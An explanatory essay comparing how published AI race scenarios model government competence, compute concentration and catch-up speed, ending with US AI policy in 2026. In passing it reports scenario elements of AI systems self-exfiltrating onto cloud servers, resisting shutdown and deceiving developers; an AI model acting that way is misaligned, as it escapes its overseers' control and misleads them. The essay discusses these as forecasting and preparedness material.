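# State Competence and Catch-up Capacity in AI Scenario Forecasts

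## What do state competence and catch-up capacity mean in an AI forecast?

A scenario forecast is a dated story about the future with explicit assumptions. Forecasts about artificial intelligence (AI) usually cover the next few years and follow companies and governments, mainly in the United States and China, as they compete to build more capable systems. When a forecast includes a second country, the writer has to assume how well its government can direct people, money and computing power toward a technology (state competence), and how fast a country that is behind can close the gap (catch-up capacity). Changing either assumption can move events in the forecast by years.

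### Stories and odds

A probability forecast names an event and a date and gives the odds, for example a 15% chance that a Chinese company has the world's most capable model at the end of 2028. After enough such forecasts, anyone can check whether events given 15% odds happened about 15% of the time. Scenario planners and forecasters have long disagreed about whether such forecasts are possible for large questions. According to *Can We Reconcile Narrativist and Probabilistic Modes of Thinking?* (Tetlock and Scoblic, 2021), scenario planners hold that there are so many possible futures that one can judge only their plausibility, while forecasters think they can work out the odds.

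Scenario writers therefore tend to produce sets of futures. For *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026), the UK Government Office for Science (GO-Science) combined six critical uncertainties in different ways to write five narratives. It expects the real future to contain elements of each, so the narratives are not mutually exclusive and it would make no sense to give them probabilities that add up to 100%. The Centre for Future Generations (CFG), a European think tank, used a more mechanical method. It chose nine yes/no parameters, which give 512 combinations, removed those it found inconsistent, implausible or irrelevant, and grouped the rest into about ten types. One of its rules was that a US–China arms race happens only if AI can already speed up AI research at least threefold. CFG assumed that governments would probably not treat AI as a security priority before then, which a reader can dispute.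 Other writers commit to one storyline, as the AI Futures Project did in *AI 2027*, which it calls a "descriptive forecast" in *Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy*.

Writing a forecast as a story forces detail. The AI Futures Project argues that many policy proposals stop looking workable when someone tries to write down a plausible course of events in which they help. But a story that rests on ten independent assumptions, each 80% likely, has about an 11% chance of being right as a whole. In *A Better Crystal Ball* (2021), Scoblic and Tetlock propose combining stories with probability estimates, so that people write plausible futures and then judge how likely each one is. This requires assumptions precise enough to be given a probability, and "the government mobilises effectively" is too vague for that.

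### State capacity and state competence

Political scientists use the term state capacity for a state's general ability to tax, administer and carry out policy. The sociologist Michael Mann (1984), in *The autonomous power of the state*, distinguished two senses in which a state can be powerful. Despotic power is the range of actions a ruling elite can take without routine negotiation with groups outside the state. Infrastructural power is the state's capacity to reach into society and carry out its decisions across the whole territory. A Roman emperor had great despotic power but little infrastructural power, since he could order almost anything but had trouble reaching people far from Rome. Modern democracies are the reverse, since their politicians cannot seize a rival's property on a whim but can tax nearly everyone's income at source.

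Forecasters can easily mistake despotic power for infrastructural power. An authoritarian government may decide quickly and still carry out its decisions badly. Mann suggests that Nazi Germany and the Soviet Union probably gave up some infrastructural reach for despotic power, and that neither mobilised its society in the Second World War as far as Britain did. He makes this point in passing and gives no figures, so it is only a reason for caution.

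In *What Is Governance?*, the political scientist Francis Fukuyama (2013) builds on Mann's second kind of power. He defines governance as a government's ability to make and enforce rules and to deliver services, whether or not the government is democratic. The definition covers how well officials carry out goals, not whether the goals are good. Governance in this sense is hard to measure. The usual measure is how much tax a state collects, but the United States collected far more during the two world wars than in peacetime, so the peacetime figure partly reflects what Americans want from government. A state can also collect a lot and waste it. Capacity also varies between agencies. Fukuyama cites research on more than 300 Brazilian federal agencies, some of them "islands of excellence". Most indices of state capacity are national averages, which would hide such agencies.

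State competence is narrower and means how well a government turns a decision into a result in a given programme. It can differ between programmes, so a rich, well-run country can botch its chip programme and a poor one can have an excellent rocket agency. According to Washington Monthly's *Fukuyama on Measuring Governance* (2013), several scholars who replied to Fukuyama objected that he concentrates on governments and neglects private actors. The objection is especially strong in AI, where companies build the most capable models. A government's competence there depends heavily on how well it can direct those companies, buy from them or stay out of their way.

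### Four steps from notice to result

A government's part in a technology race has four steps. First, officials must notice that a technology matters or that a rival is ahead. Second, someone must decide to act, usually the political leader (the head of the government). Third, ministries and companies must gather money, engineers, sites, electricity and chips. Fourth, the people in the programme must turn those resources into something that works, which may depend a good deal on the programme head, who runs that particular project. Mobilisation covers the second and third steps, in which a government decides to put large resources behind one technology and carries out that decision.

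In an invented example, two governments try to match an AI milestone reached by a foreign company. Each can spend $20 billion a year on compute, the processing power of the chips that train and run AI models. Matching the milestone takes $30 billion of compute in a single project. Government A gives one project 75% of its compute, or $15 billion a year, and needs two years. Government B has to satisfy several ministries and provinces, so its largest project gets 30%, or $6 billion a year, and needs five years. The governments differ in their concentration share, the fraction of a country's AI compute that goes to its largest single project.

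| Step | Government A | Government B |
|---|---|---|
| Noticing | 3 months | 9 months |
| Deciding | 3 months | 15 months |
| Gathering resources | 6 months | 12 months |
| Turning resources into results | 24 months | 60 months |
| Total | 3 years | 8 years |

The two countries have equal annual budgets, but their results come five years apart. The concentration share accounts for three of those years, and the other two pass before either project starts its main work. A forecaster who compared only the budgets would have predicted the same date for both.

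In real programmes the steps overlap and money is rarely the only limit, but separating them makes it easier to see what a given assumption covers. For example, CFG counts the US–China rivalry as escalating once both governments have launched big projects, such as investments of more than $10 billion, to outpace each other. That settles the second step and some of the third, but not whether either project works. In Mann's terms, despotic power might speed up the decision, but the last two steps depend on infrastructural power and on the country's companies.

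### Building a technology and responding to its dangers

A government that is good at building a technology may be poor at responding to its dangers. In *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness*, Mengesha, Collins and colleagues (2026) consider an unreleased AI model that copies itself out of a company's systems and onto rented cloud computers. They list what a state would need to respond: someone to detect the escape, an agency responsible for the problem, and the legal power to make computing providers shut the model down. Having the best AI project in the world would not guarantee any of these, and a country with no advanced AI industry could have all three.

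Preparing for one danger may not help much with the next. Mengesha and colleagues point to Britain, where an influenza pandemic topped the official risk register from 2008 to 2020. The plans did not anticipate spread by people without symptoms, the defining feature of COVID-19, and this weakened the response.

The same team rated 13 things a government might have to do in an AI crisis against a library of scenarios. In the large majority of cases, they judged that a government could act in time only if it had prepared beforehand. Existing institutions looked better placed for biological and cyber attacks than for a loss of control over AI systems, where up to 12 of the 13 abilities had no substitute. These are the researchers' own ratings, at most two for each ability, and they present them as a trial of the method. If the pattern holds, a state that has to respond to a crisis may fail because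 of a single gap, whereas a state that wants to build can survive the failure of several projects as long as one succeeds.

### Why followers can be fast, and why they often are not

The front-runner is the country or firm that has a technology first, and a follower is one that tries to match it. The lag is the time between the front-runner reaching a milestone and the follower reaching it. Catch-up capacity is a country's ability to shorten that lag. State competence contributes to it, as do the country's companies, engineers and suppliers.

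The classic argument that being behind can help comes from the economic historian Alexander Gerschenkron (1962), in *Economic Backwardness in Historical Perspective*. He argued that poorer countries do not simply retrace the path of richer ones, since late starters in nineteenth-century Europe grew at different speeds and by different means. As Fishlow (2003) explains the argument in *Alexander Gerschenkron*, people in a backward country can see what others have achieved, and the contrast with their own stagnation creates political tension. That tension pushes them to invent substitutes for whatever they lack. Britain industrialised largely through markets. Germany, short of capital, relied on large banks, and Russia, further behind, relied on the state. The more backward the country, the more it intervened in the economy, the bigger its plants and the more it depended on borrowed technology.

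A follower can move fast because it borrows from the front-runner. It knows the technology can work, copies the design that succeeded, and skips the front-runner's dead ends. In *Catching Up, Forging Ahead, and Falling Behind* (1986), the economist Moses Abramovitz explains the mechanism for whole economies. When a front-runner replaces an old machine, it gains only the progress made since it bought that machine. A follower gains more because the equipment it replaces was out of date even when new. By the same logic, the follower's gains shrink as it gets closer to the front-runner.

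Catch-up capacity depends mainly on how much a follower can copy. *Innovation and catching-up* (Fagerberg and Godinho, 2003) contrasts Gerschenkron's view with that of the earlier economist Thorstein Veblen. Veblen thought machine technology had made knowledge explicit and portable, so a latecomer could adopt it ready-made. Gerschenkron thought catching up was hard because each generation of technology needed larger plants and new institutions to finance them. One major obstacle to copying is tacit knowledge, the know-how that engineers cannot fully write down. Another is that a factory needs hundreds of specialised suppliers around it, and a follower may have few. Abramovitz adds "social capability", roughly a country's technical skills and its political, commercial and financial institutions. He argues that a country has the strongest potential to catch up when it is behind in technology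 but ahead in social capability, though he admits that no one knows exactly what social capability is or how to measure it.

Forecasters can express catch-up as a speed ratio, the time the front-runner needed for a stretch of development divided by the time the follower needs. Suppose the front-runner took six years to get from one milestone to the next, and the follower, which reached the first milestone three years later, takes four. The speed ratio is 1.5, and the lag falls from three years to one. With a ratio of 1, the lag would stay the same. Abramovitz argued that a follower's leaps shrink as it catches up, so a ratio measured while a country was far behind will probably be too high for the last stretch.

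### Chips and compute

AI has its own version of the supplier problem. Developers have improved their models largely by using more compute, both in training and in answering questions, and compute requires chips and electricity. *AGI, Governments, and Free Societies* (Bullock, Hammond and Krier, 2025) cites an analysis by the research group Epoch, which found that by 2030 developers could probably run training about 10,000 times larger than for the models of the time. Electricity and chip manufacturing were the nearest limits. Chipmakers use lithography machines to print circuit patterns onto silicon with light, either deep ultraviolet (DUV) in the older method or extreme ultraviolet (EUV) in the newer, finer one. Few companies can make these machines or run them well, so a government with plenty of money may still be unable to get the chips. However, the paper also reports that the compute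 needed to reach a fixed level of performance has halved about every eight months since 2012. A follower two years behind would then need about an eighth of the compute that the front-runner used, provided it can learn the better methods.

### Base rates and reference classes

To put numbers on state competence and catch-up capacity, forecasters usually start with a base rate, meaning how often or how fast something happened in past cases. The set of cases counted is called the reference class, and the choice of class can affect the estimate more than the counting does. If 20 governments tried to match a foreign technology and five succeeded within ten years, the base rate is 25%. Excluding ten that gave up early raises it to 50%.

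The literature on catching up relies too heavily on successful cases. Abramovitz ranked 16 countries by productivity in 1870 and by growth from then to 1979, and found a correlation of −0.97, meaning that the countries that started lowest almost always grew fastest. But all 16 were industrialised by the time he wrote, so any that started low must have grown quickly to be in the sample. Fishlow similarly criticises Gerschenkron for giving failed cases little place in his theory, though Gerschenkron did discuss Austria as a failure. A forecaster who takes a speed ratio only from the successes will overestimate the likely speed of every follower.

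## How do published AI scenarios represent government competence?

Most published AI scenarios convey their assumptions about state competence through the plot rather than stating them explicitly, for example when a president waits a month too long or a ministry fills a data centre on schedule. Readers can compare scenarios by what triggers a government to act, how long it takes to do so, what share of the country's compute it concentrates in its largest project, and how efficiently that project uses its chips.

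*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) gives the most detail on all four. It follows two fictional companies, OpenBrain in the United States and DeepCent in China, month by month. In the scenario, AI systems take over much of AI research during 2027, so a few months' delay in gathering chips or tightening security can decide the race.

### What makes a government act, and how soon

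In *AI 2027*, China's General Secretary prefers factories to software and distrusts software companies. By mid-2026, American restrictions on selling advanced chips to China have helped to limit the country to about 12% of the world's AI compute, and DeepCent lags OpenBrain by about six months. After hawks in the Communist Party warn that China can no longer ignore the AI race, he starts to nationalise AI research. Companies begin sharing ideas immediately, and over the following year the best researchers join a collective under DeepCent. *AI 2027* explains the pressure on him, but not why he yields in mid-2026 rather than a year later or never.

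AI 2027, by Kokotajlo and colleagues, assumes an American government that buys slowly but tightens security quickly. The Pentagon starts contracting OpenBrain in late 2026, but bureaucracy and procurement rules delay the work. In early 2027 officials see a model that hacks almost as well as the best humans. A staffer drafts a memo with options from business as usual to full nationalisation, but the President, advised by people from the tech industry, only adds security requirements to OpenBrain's contract. China steals the model soon afterwards. When the government later demands security clearances for OpenBrain's staff, most come through within two months. After a leak to the New York Times in October, the government sets up a committee that gives officials a share in running the company, apparently within weeks.

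The Centre for Future Generations' *The future of AI* contains five scenarios, and the competence of the American and Chinese governments varies between them. In "Diplomacy", bureaucratic hurdles and poor information keep both governments from setting up streamlined military AI programmes in 2026, and defence officials do not know what their own countries' companies have built. In "Arms race", the American president starts a secret partnership with the three top AI companies in the second half of 2026. China finds out quickly, merges its companies into a consortium and begins a computing zone near the Three Gorges Dam. The American campus reaches full capacity roughly 12 to 18 months after the decision.

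Both stories start in mid-2025 with the same institutions. The main difference is how badly the two governments want AI for military use, and in the stories that desire is nearly enough to get it. A strong motive could well speed up the decision, but it is less clear why it would speed up construction. The Centre for Future Generations opens each scenario with a list of baseline assumptions, which is more than most scenario writers do. The list for "Diplomacy" covers technology, public concern and the effects of a crisis, but not the bureaucratic hurdles, which appear only in the narrative.

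One member of the *AI 2027* team later wrote a longer-range scenario in which a different trigger prompts China's government to act. By late 2026, Chinese AI companies have spent a year fighting software bugs on domestically made chips. The government responds by tripling its support for the chip industry from about $40 billion to $120 billion a year, or from 1% to 3% of the national budget. It backs several national champions but does not reorganise the industry by merging them. The scenario does not explain why support triples instead of doubling.

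Some scenarios have no trigger or delay. GO-Science describes the world as it stands in 2030. In its "Take-Off" scenario, the top American AI companies belong to a public-private partnership, and China has fully nationalised its AI sector but is still catching up. In two of the milder scenarios, "Augmented Growth" and "Transformation Economy", the American government steers the companies through policy without owning them. A policy team can test its plans against these end states, but they don't show how long a government took to get there or what it did first.

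### How much of a country's compute one project gets

In *AI 2027*, soon after China's General Secretary commits to a national AI push, almost 50% of the country's AI compute is working for the DeepCent collective, and over 80% of new chips go to a new computing zone at the Tianwan nuclear power plant. That share of new chips passes 90% by the end of 2026. In August 2027, the zone holds about 60% of China's AI compute, and DeepCent uses another 15% elsewhere. Kokotajlo and colleagues explain in a note that the early figure is "only" 50% because the remaining chips run things like social-media recommendations, and many sit in small, scattered clusters. They do not address the harder question of how a government that has only just changed its policy could redirect as much as 50%.

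*Why America Wins*, an AI Futures Project essay defending the scenario's treatment of China, estimates that in 2024 the United States had about 75% of the world's advanced AI chips, China 15% and everyone else 10%. It expects little change through 2027. Many companies share the chips in each country. Google, probably the American company with the most compute, had about 15% of the world total, and China's DeepSeek barely 1%. In the scenario, China gathers 10% of the world's compute into one national project, while the top American project has 15–20%, so the two projects are much closer in size than the two countries' totals. Algorithmic ideas also leak between companies, since researchers change jobs and anyone can study a released model. For these reasons the AI Futures Project puts China's lag at only three to six months through 2028.

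These figures imply a concentration share of about 67% for China (10 out of 15) and 20–27% for the United States (15–20 out of 75). The size of China's project depends heavily on that 67%. If China concentrated its chips only as well as the United States, its largest project would have 3–4% of the world's compute, a fifth of the American project's share. If China reached 100%, the project would have 15%, matching the lower American figure. If the United States reached 67%, its largest project would have 50%, five times China's share. In *AI 2027*, the White House considers a plan of this kind, using the Defense Production Act, a law that lets the president direct private industry, to hand other companies' data centres to OpenBrain. This would raise OpenBrain's share of world compute from 20% to 50%, but the plan remains a contingency at that point in the story.

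The AI Futures Project lists three assumptions behind its forecast of a modest American lead:

- The United States continues to enforce its chip controls poorly.
- China centralises almost all of its compute, and the United States barely centralises at all.
- China does this quickly, starting in 2026 and nearly finishing by 2027.

The essay calls its three assumptions conservative because relaxing any one of them would widen the American lead. All three are about state competence, and the essay gives no evidence that China could meet the second and third. It does not need any for its own purpose, since a forecaster who expects China to lose can safely assume its government is very effective. But *AI 2027* includes the same concentration in its storyline, where readers will take it as what the writers expect to happen rather than as a generous upper bound.

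The assumptions are also conservative only if AI develops fast. The AI Futures Project expects AI systems to begin rapidly accelerating AI research in 2027–2028, but concedes that if this happens in the 2030s instead, China will be in a strong position, with more chips of its own and a large advantage in energy. The member of the *AI 2027* team who wrote the longer-range scenario similarly concluded that a fast takeoff favours the United States and a slow one favours China. The timeline also determines which kind of competence matters, and a government may be good at one kind and poor at another. In two years it can do little more than redistribute chips that already exist or are on order, but in ten it can build factories and train engineers.

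### How well a project uses its chips

Scenario writers say least about how a project turns its chips into a working model. In *AI 2027*, DeepCent has about half of OpenBrain's compute, spread over a mixture of weaker chips that are hard to connect. Its software is worse and its training runs fail more often. Kokotajlo and colleagues describe fixing this as "mostly a matter of effort and testing" and give the job to the AI model that China has just stolen. Within about a month, DeepCent uses its chips almost as well as the American companies do. A good AI programmer might be well suited to such work, but Kokotajlo and colleagues resolve one of the largest uncertainties about a lagging project in a single footnote.

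In "Arms race", the Centre for Future Generations tells a similar story with a different result. China steals American models in 2027 and has fully caught up by June, but then falls somewhat behind again because it has weaker infrastructure and lacks tacit technical knowledge. The two teams thus disagree about whether a stolen model lets a follower overcome its engineering problems, and neither explains its assumption.

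Writers also disagree about whether the Chinese state gets value for its money. *AI and Geopolitics* (Pavel, Ke and colleagues, 2023), written for the American research organisation RAND, presents four scenarios that differ in who controls AI. In "Chinese Surprise", China's companies and laboratories overtake their foreign rivals, partly because they have become better at absorbing large amounts of government funding. They also share computing infrastructure. The ability to absorb funding is close to state competence, but the paper gives no measure of it and no reason why it would improve. The experts consulted for the paper thought China highly unlikely to produce a major new AI advance, because they considered the United States better at empowering private innovators. Planners may still want a scenario that experts doubt, but this one assumes greater competence to make the story work, so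 it doesn't show what the writers believe.

### Scenarios in which Washington is the variable

*2028* (2026), by the American AI company Anthropic, describes two futures that depend mainly on what American officials do. In the first, they close loopholes in the export controls and pay for proper enforcement. They also disrupt distillation, in which Chinese companies train their own models on the outputs of American ones. In 2028, American models are 12–24 months ahead, and the lead is growing. In the second, officials leave the loopholes open or loosen the controls, and Chinese models are only a few months behind.

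In both futures, Chinese state spending on chips fails to close the gap. Anthropic points out that Beijing began its big chip programmes years before the export controls and that its chipmakers are still far behind. It cites an estimate that Huawei will make only 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026, and 2% in 2027. This evidence is about making chips, and neither future considers that Beijing might pool the chips it already has, which is the most important move in *AI 2027*. The second future does credit the Chinese state with competence in deploying AI, through a whole-of-nation push across the economy and the military.

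Anthropic has a direct interest in the argument because its models compete with Chinese ones, it accuses Chinese companies of copying American models, and the policies it recommends would hold those competitors back. This does not make its figures wrong, but it does mean that the two futures serve as a case for a policy. Anthropic does not say how likely either one is.

The AI Futures Project has no such commercial stake, but it agrees that American enforcement matters a great deal. It says the Bureau of Industry and Security, which administers the chip controls, has a budget of only $200 million, and it thinks a few hundred million dollars more could decide the race. With mediocre enforcement, it expects a slight American lead in 2027 to shrink to almost nothing by 2030. With strong enforcement, it expects the lead to last until 2035 or beyond. Scenario teams rarely state, as this one does,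 how their forecasts change with a government's performance.

The AI Futures Project handles competence much more loosely in *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026). The main changes from *AI 2027* are that OpenBrain has two close American rivals and its most advanced model does not accept being shut down. Among the minor changes, the American government "reacts somewhat more competently" to the rapid progress in AI. The scenario keeps the original dates, and its stated reason is that changing too many variables at once would muddy the analysis. But it changes the government's competence together with the difficulty of controlling AI and the power of AI persuasion, so a reader cannot tell which later events depend on a better government, or how much better it is.

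GO-Science deliberately leaves British policy out of its scenarios because officials are meant to use them to test that policy. This reason does not apply to the American and Chinese governments, whose actions do appear. None of the six critical uncertainties behind the scenarios covers how well a state carries out its decisions, although GO-Science concludes that outcomes depend partly on "institutional capacity". GO-Science may have left this out because a seventh uncertainty would have complicated the exercise. As a result, "Take-Off" assumes that the American partnership works, since the storyline depends on it.

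### The assumptions side by side

The concentration shares for *AI 2027* and *Why America Wins* in the table follow from the compute figures that their writers give.

| Scenario | Trigger | Delay | Concentration | Efficiency | Who is competent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *AI 2027*, China (Kokotajlo and colleagues) | General Secretary changes his mind, mid-2026 | Up to a year to merge the top researchers | Almost 50%, then about 75% by August 2027 | Nearly equal to US companies about a month after a theft | China, at concentrating chips and at spying |
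| *AI 2027*, United States (Kokotajlo and colleagues) | Theft of a model, then a leaked memo | Slow procurement, fast security measures | About 29% | Best in the story | Companies more than government |
| *Why America Wins* (AI Futures Project) | Not stated | Starts in 2026, nearly complete by 2027 | China 67%, US 20–27% | Chinese companies pay about 60% more for compute than they would without controls | China at concentrating; US poor at enforcing |
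| Competing superhuman AIs (AI Futures Project) | Rapid AI progress | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | US "somewhat more" than in *AI 2027* |
| "Diplomacy" (Centre for Future Generations) | An AI copies itself out of a company's control, late 2027 | Summit agrees on joint research within months | Not stated | Not stated | Neither at first; several states after the incident |
| "Arms race" (Centre for Future Generations) | Breakthrough in AI hacking, 2026 | Roughly 12–18 months to full US capacity | Top three US companies together; Chinese companies in one consortium | China held back by infrastructure and know-how | Both |
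| Two futures for 2028 (Anthropic) | US officials act on loopholes, or do not | Effect visible by 2028 | Not considered | Chinese chip spending achieves little | Depends on the US |
| "Take-Off" (GO-Science) | Arms race | Complete by 2030 | One US partnership; Chinese sector nationalised | Not stated | Not an uncertainty in the method |
| "Chinese Surprise" (Pavel and colleagues) | Not stated | Not stated | Shared national infrastructure | China absorbs state funding well | China |

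The rows are not fully independent. The Centre for Future Generations gathered informal feedback from other scenario teams, including the one behind *AI 2027*, and its "Arms race" shares several details with that scenario. In both, Chinese planners build a computing zone beside a large power station and delay stealing an American model because they expect only one chance. "Take-Off" also has a leaked memo about a model that deceives its developers, and a warning that a small lead could leave an adversary "blind and defenceless", which appears almost word for word in *AI 2027*. If three scenarios have China nationalising its AI companies, that may reflect only one team's judgement.

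### Why writers commit to one value

Kokotajlo and colleagues write of their scenario that "much of this is guesswork", though they also did background research and interviewed experts. They kept asking what would happen next, and several times scrapped the whole draft and restarted. They are unsure what legal form the Pentagon's contract with OpenBrain would take, but chose a specific one "for the sake of concreteness". Before they wrote the scenario, two of them ran a workshop with a test that a critic who finds a storyline implausible should be able to name a change that would make it more likely while keeping it just as specific. A writer who accepts that test has to choose a single path, and therefore a single level of competence for each government.

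This is a fair defence of writing a single story, but the most likely outcome can still be a poor guide, especially for delays. Suppose a forecaster gives a government a 40% chance of pooling its country's chips within six months, a 30% chance of taking two years and a 30% chance of never managing it. The story will show the chips pooled within six months, even though the forecaster sees a 60% chance that the government will take longer or fail. Delays can run on for years but cannot fall below zero, so stories built from the most likely delays will tend to show governments acting too soon.

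A scenario that follows one path can still give ranges beside it, as the *AI 2027* team did for technical steps. Inference Magazine's critical review of *AI 2027* reports an 80% confidence interval of two weeks to 18 months for one of the skills an AI programmer would need, and one month to four years for making such a programmer cheap and fast enough. The storyline gives no comparable range for the General Secretary's decision or for the share of China's chips that he can redirect. Since he controls the second-largest stock of AI compute in the story, ranges for these could matter as much as the technical ones.

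The reviewer also objects to how political leaders behave. In the bad ending, an American oversight committee is "jubilant" at the chance to beat China, and the President refuses to negotiate because the United States is winning. The reviewer thinks this misrepresents how great powers treat threats to nuclear deterrence, and adds that countries other than the United States and China have only minor roles. He quotes Saffron Huang, a researcher at Anthropic, who accused the writers of "burying critical assumptions". These complaints are more about judgement than competence, since the government in the story is able to carry out its bad decisions. The reviewer also admits that he finds it hard to say what a responsible government would do.

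A scenario can attach odds to a plot point without much work. The *AI 2027* team member who wrote that China triples its chip subsidies also wrote that Chinese engineers develop lithography twice as fast as the Dutch company ASML did. After talking to experts, he added a note that he now put progress that fast at about his 30th percentile rather than his median. He left the story unchanged, but readers can see which part he now considers optimistic for China.

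## How likely are governments to take charge of frontier AI, and how fast?

In many race scenarios, a government at some point takes over the development of frontier AI, the most capable models of the time. In 2025 the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), an American think tank, tried to estimate the probability of this in the United States. *The US Government's Role in Advanced AI Development* (Anderson-Samways and Delaney, 2025) describes a three-hour online workshop with six professional forecasters and five experts on American AI policy. The experts' past employers included the Defense Department, the CIA and two large AI companies.

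### What counts as taking charge

The participants estimated how likely it is that a government-led project would build the first AI system that makes research on AI algorithms ten times faster, assuming that someone in the United States builds it by the end of 2035. In principle, one could test for this speedup by giving some research teams ten weeks without recent AI tools and others one week with the new system, then asking judges to compare the results blind.

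IAPS counts a project as government-led only if the government decides whether and when development of the model starts and stops, and acquires the finished model so that it can choose how to use it. A president's power to halt a company's training run is not enough if the company keeps the finished model. A law requiring companies to hand over copies of militarily important models is not enough either, because the companies would still decide when to start and stop development.

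On average, the participants gave a 34% chance, with forecasters averaging 28% and policy experts 40%. Each participant also gave a 90% interval, the range in which they thought a perfectly rational and fully informed forecaster's answer would fall. The average interval ran from 11% to 61%.

The 34% is the sum of the probabilities for five routes. The group gave 14% to a consortium, in which the government coordinates two or more laboratories, and 9% to a voluntary contract with a single company. It gave 4% to a government laboratory doing the whole job and another 4% to nationalisation, which here meant moving a project from a company to a government laboratory partway through. Legal compulsion of a company received 3%. Four participants preferred the consortium because the government would not want to pick a winner among the companies. Four others pointed out that government laboratories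 are far behind the companies in compute and especially in talent. If the government did lead a project, the group saw a 46% chance that the military or the intelligence agencies would control it.

Three participants thought competition with China could push Washington to start its own project. But four expected the government to prefer a supporting role, and four thought the system might arrive within a few years, before a slow-moving government had a plan. The last four differ from *AI 2027*, in which rapid progress provokes governments into acting.

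### Five histories to choose from

Before the final estimates, IAPS showed the group 35 past American innovations, sorted into five reference classes, and the share of each class that met its definition of government-led.

| Reference class | Why advanced AI might belong | Government-led |
|---|---|---|
| Past AI developments | Same field, and companies may keep the lead they already have | 23% |
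| General-purpose technologies | Useful across the economy, so profitable for companies | 40% |
| Dual-use technologies | Both beneficial and harmful uses | 57% |
| Ambitious science and engineering projects | Hard to build, with an uncertain pay-off | 63% |
| Megaprojects costing over 0.1% of US GDP | Very expensive | 78% |

A forecaster who treats advanced AI as a megaproject starts at 78%, and one who treats it as the next step in AI research starts at 23%. The data don't show which is right. IAPS also built a tool that let participants weight the reference classes. Equal weights gave 59%, with a 90% interval of 21–88%.

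The choice between classes has to depend on why each has the share it does. Governments have probably led most megaprojects because few others could pay for them. That reason is weaker for AI. The companies whose executives met President Trump in September 2026 are spending hundreds of billions of dollars on AI infrastructure, according to *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026). The past-AI class has the opposite weakness, since earlier models mattered much less to national security than a system that speeds up research tenfold would. Like the research on catching up, the dataset leaves out failed attempts. One participant noted that it contains no case of nationalisation.

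### Opinions that barely moved

Eight of the eleven participants raised their overall estimate because of the historical data, but the changes were mostly small. Participants' first estimates accounted for about 90% of the variation in their final ones (R² = 0.9). The group did not become more confident, as the average width of its intervals went from 48.9 to 50.1 percentage points. The two participants with the lowest final estimates began with narrow intervals (2–16% and 0–25%) and ended with much wider ones (0–35% and 1–40%).

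The 34% is therefore close to what these eleven people would have said without meeting, and another eleven might well have produced a different number. Their disagreement seems to come from different views of how governments behave, which three hours of discussion and a spreadsheet did not change. Opinion outside the workshop varied even more. Anderson-Samways and Delaney cite a forecast on Metaculus, a forecasting site, that at the time put the chance of a government project developing transformative AI at 13%, and the writer Leopold Aschenbrenner, who in 2024 predicted some form of government project by 2027 or 2028. They conclude that policy researchers should prepare for both outcomes. A scenario writer could likewise write the scenario once with a government-led project and once without.

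### Control by degrees

A yes/no question about nationalisation can miss partial forms of government control. Cheng and Katzke argued in *Soft Nationalization* (2024) that the American government is more likely to gain control of AI companies gradually than to take them over. American officials put a very high priority on military and technological superiority, so they will want a say over any AI that affects it. Owning the companies would have serious drawbacks, because several are worth more than a trillion dollars, their AI laboratories are closely tied to their other businesses, and many policymakers credit private competition for the American lead. Officials can instead begin with monitoring and security rules, then move to limits on customers or training, control over compute, or a shareholding. They would adopt stronger measures as their worries grew and nationalise only as a last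 resort.

The argument's weak point is that it treats AI much like any other industry. A government convinced that superhuman AI would settle the balance of power might not let lawsuits or share prices stop it. Defenders can answer that officials are far from convinced and would probably try milder measures during the years it took to convince them. But if AI systems start to speed up their own development within a year or two, the government may have used only the first few measures by then, which is roughly what the sceptics in the IAPS workshop expected.

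### What Washington has done

American policy in 2026 fits the gradual version better than a takeover. The nearest thing to a national AI project is the Genesis Mission, which President Trump launched in November 2025 and the Department of Energy leads. It aims to double scientific productivity within a decade, as Zhang (2026) reports in *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In*. The first year's 297 projects apply AI to scientific problems, according to the Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards to Advance Super Intelligence* (2026). They include simulating a fusion device and managing underground reservoirs for geothermal power. The 12 larger awards of October 2026 total $159 million, less than a thousandth of what the companies are spending on infrastructure. Genesis could help science considerably, but it does not put the government in charge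 of a frontier model.

The White House has dealt with the frontier companies mainly by agreement. On 29 September 2026, Trump and six of them signed an accord on "super intelligence", the administration's new name for AI in general. *AISN #83* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) lists the signatories as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia. The companies agreed to set up internal controls, hire independent auditors and create board committees to review the results. These steps are voluntary, though Trump called the accord "morally binding", and its text acknowledges that laws might follow. Within a week he had announced a Super Intelligence Force under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence (Carter, 2026, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*). The companies now have until 31 December to hire their auditors and have set January dates for control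 standards and board reviews (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*).

In June Trump said the government might take stakes in leading AI companies, naming OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI (Tech Times, *Trump Says The US Government May Take Equity Stakes*, 2026). In early July OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, was reportedly suggesting that leading AI companies each give the country 5% of their equity (Moon, *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government*, 2026). Days later, PYMNTS's *Anthropic, White House Have Not Discussed Government Stake in Firm* (2026) reported that Anthropic had not discussed a government stake with the White House. A 5% stake would bring the government money and perhaps some influence, but not the right to start or stop a training run.

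Congress has been slower. Eleven AI bills cleared committee over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September (Saxena 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford 2026) compares the three serious proposals for frontier AI that existed by early December. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department with the power to block dangerous models. The MONITOR Act would require approval before a company releases an advanced model. Hashim and colleagues remark in passing that this would formalise what the administration already does, although the published accord gives the administration a weaker role. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, goes furthest. It would put government evaluators inside the companies and let officials limit how fast capabilities grow.

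| Measure | Status, December 2026 | Could the government stop development? | Would it acquire the model? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Genesis Mission | Running | No | No |
| White House accord | Signed, voluntary | No | No |
| Equity stakes | Proposals in June and July | Not through a small stake | No |
| FRONTIER Act | Bill | It could block dangerous models | No |
| MONITOR Act | Bill | It could refuse release | No |
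| SAFE AI Act | Discussion draft | Yes, by emergency order | No |

None of these measures would meet the IAPS definition, even if Congress passed all three bills. The SAFE AI Act would bring the country close to the IAPS example in which a president can halt training but does not take the model. Washington could therefore gain a great deal of control over AI, and the answer to the workshop's question would still be no.

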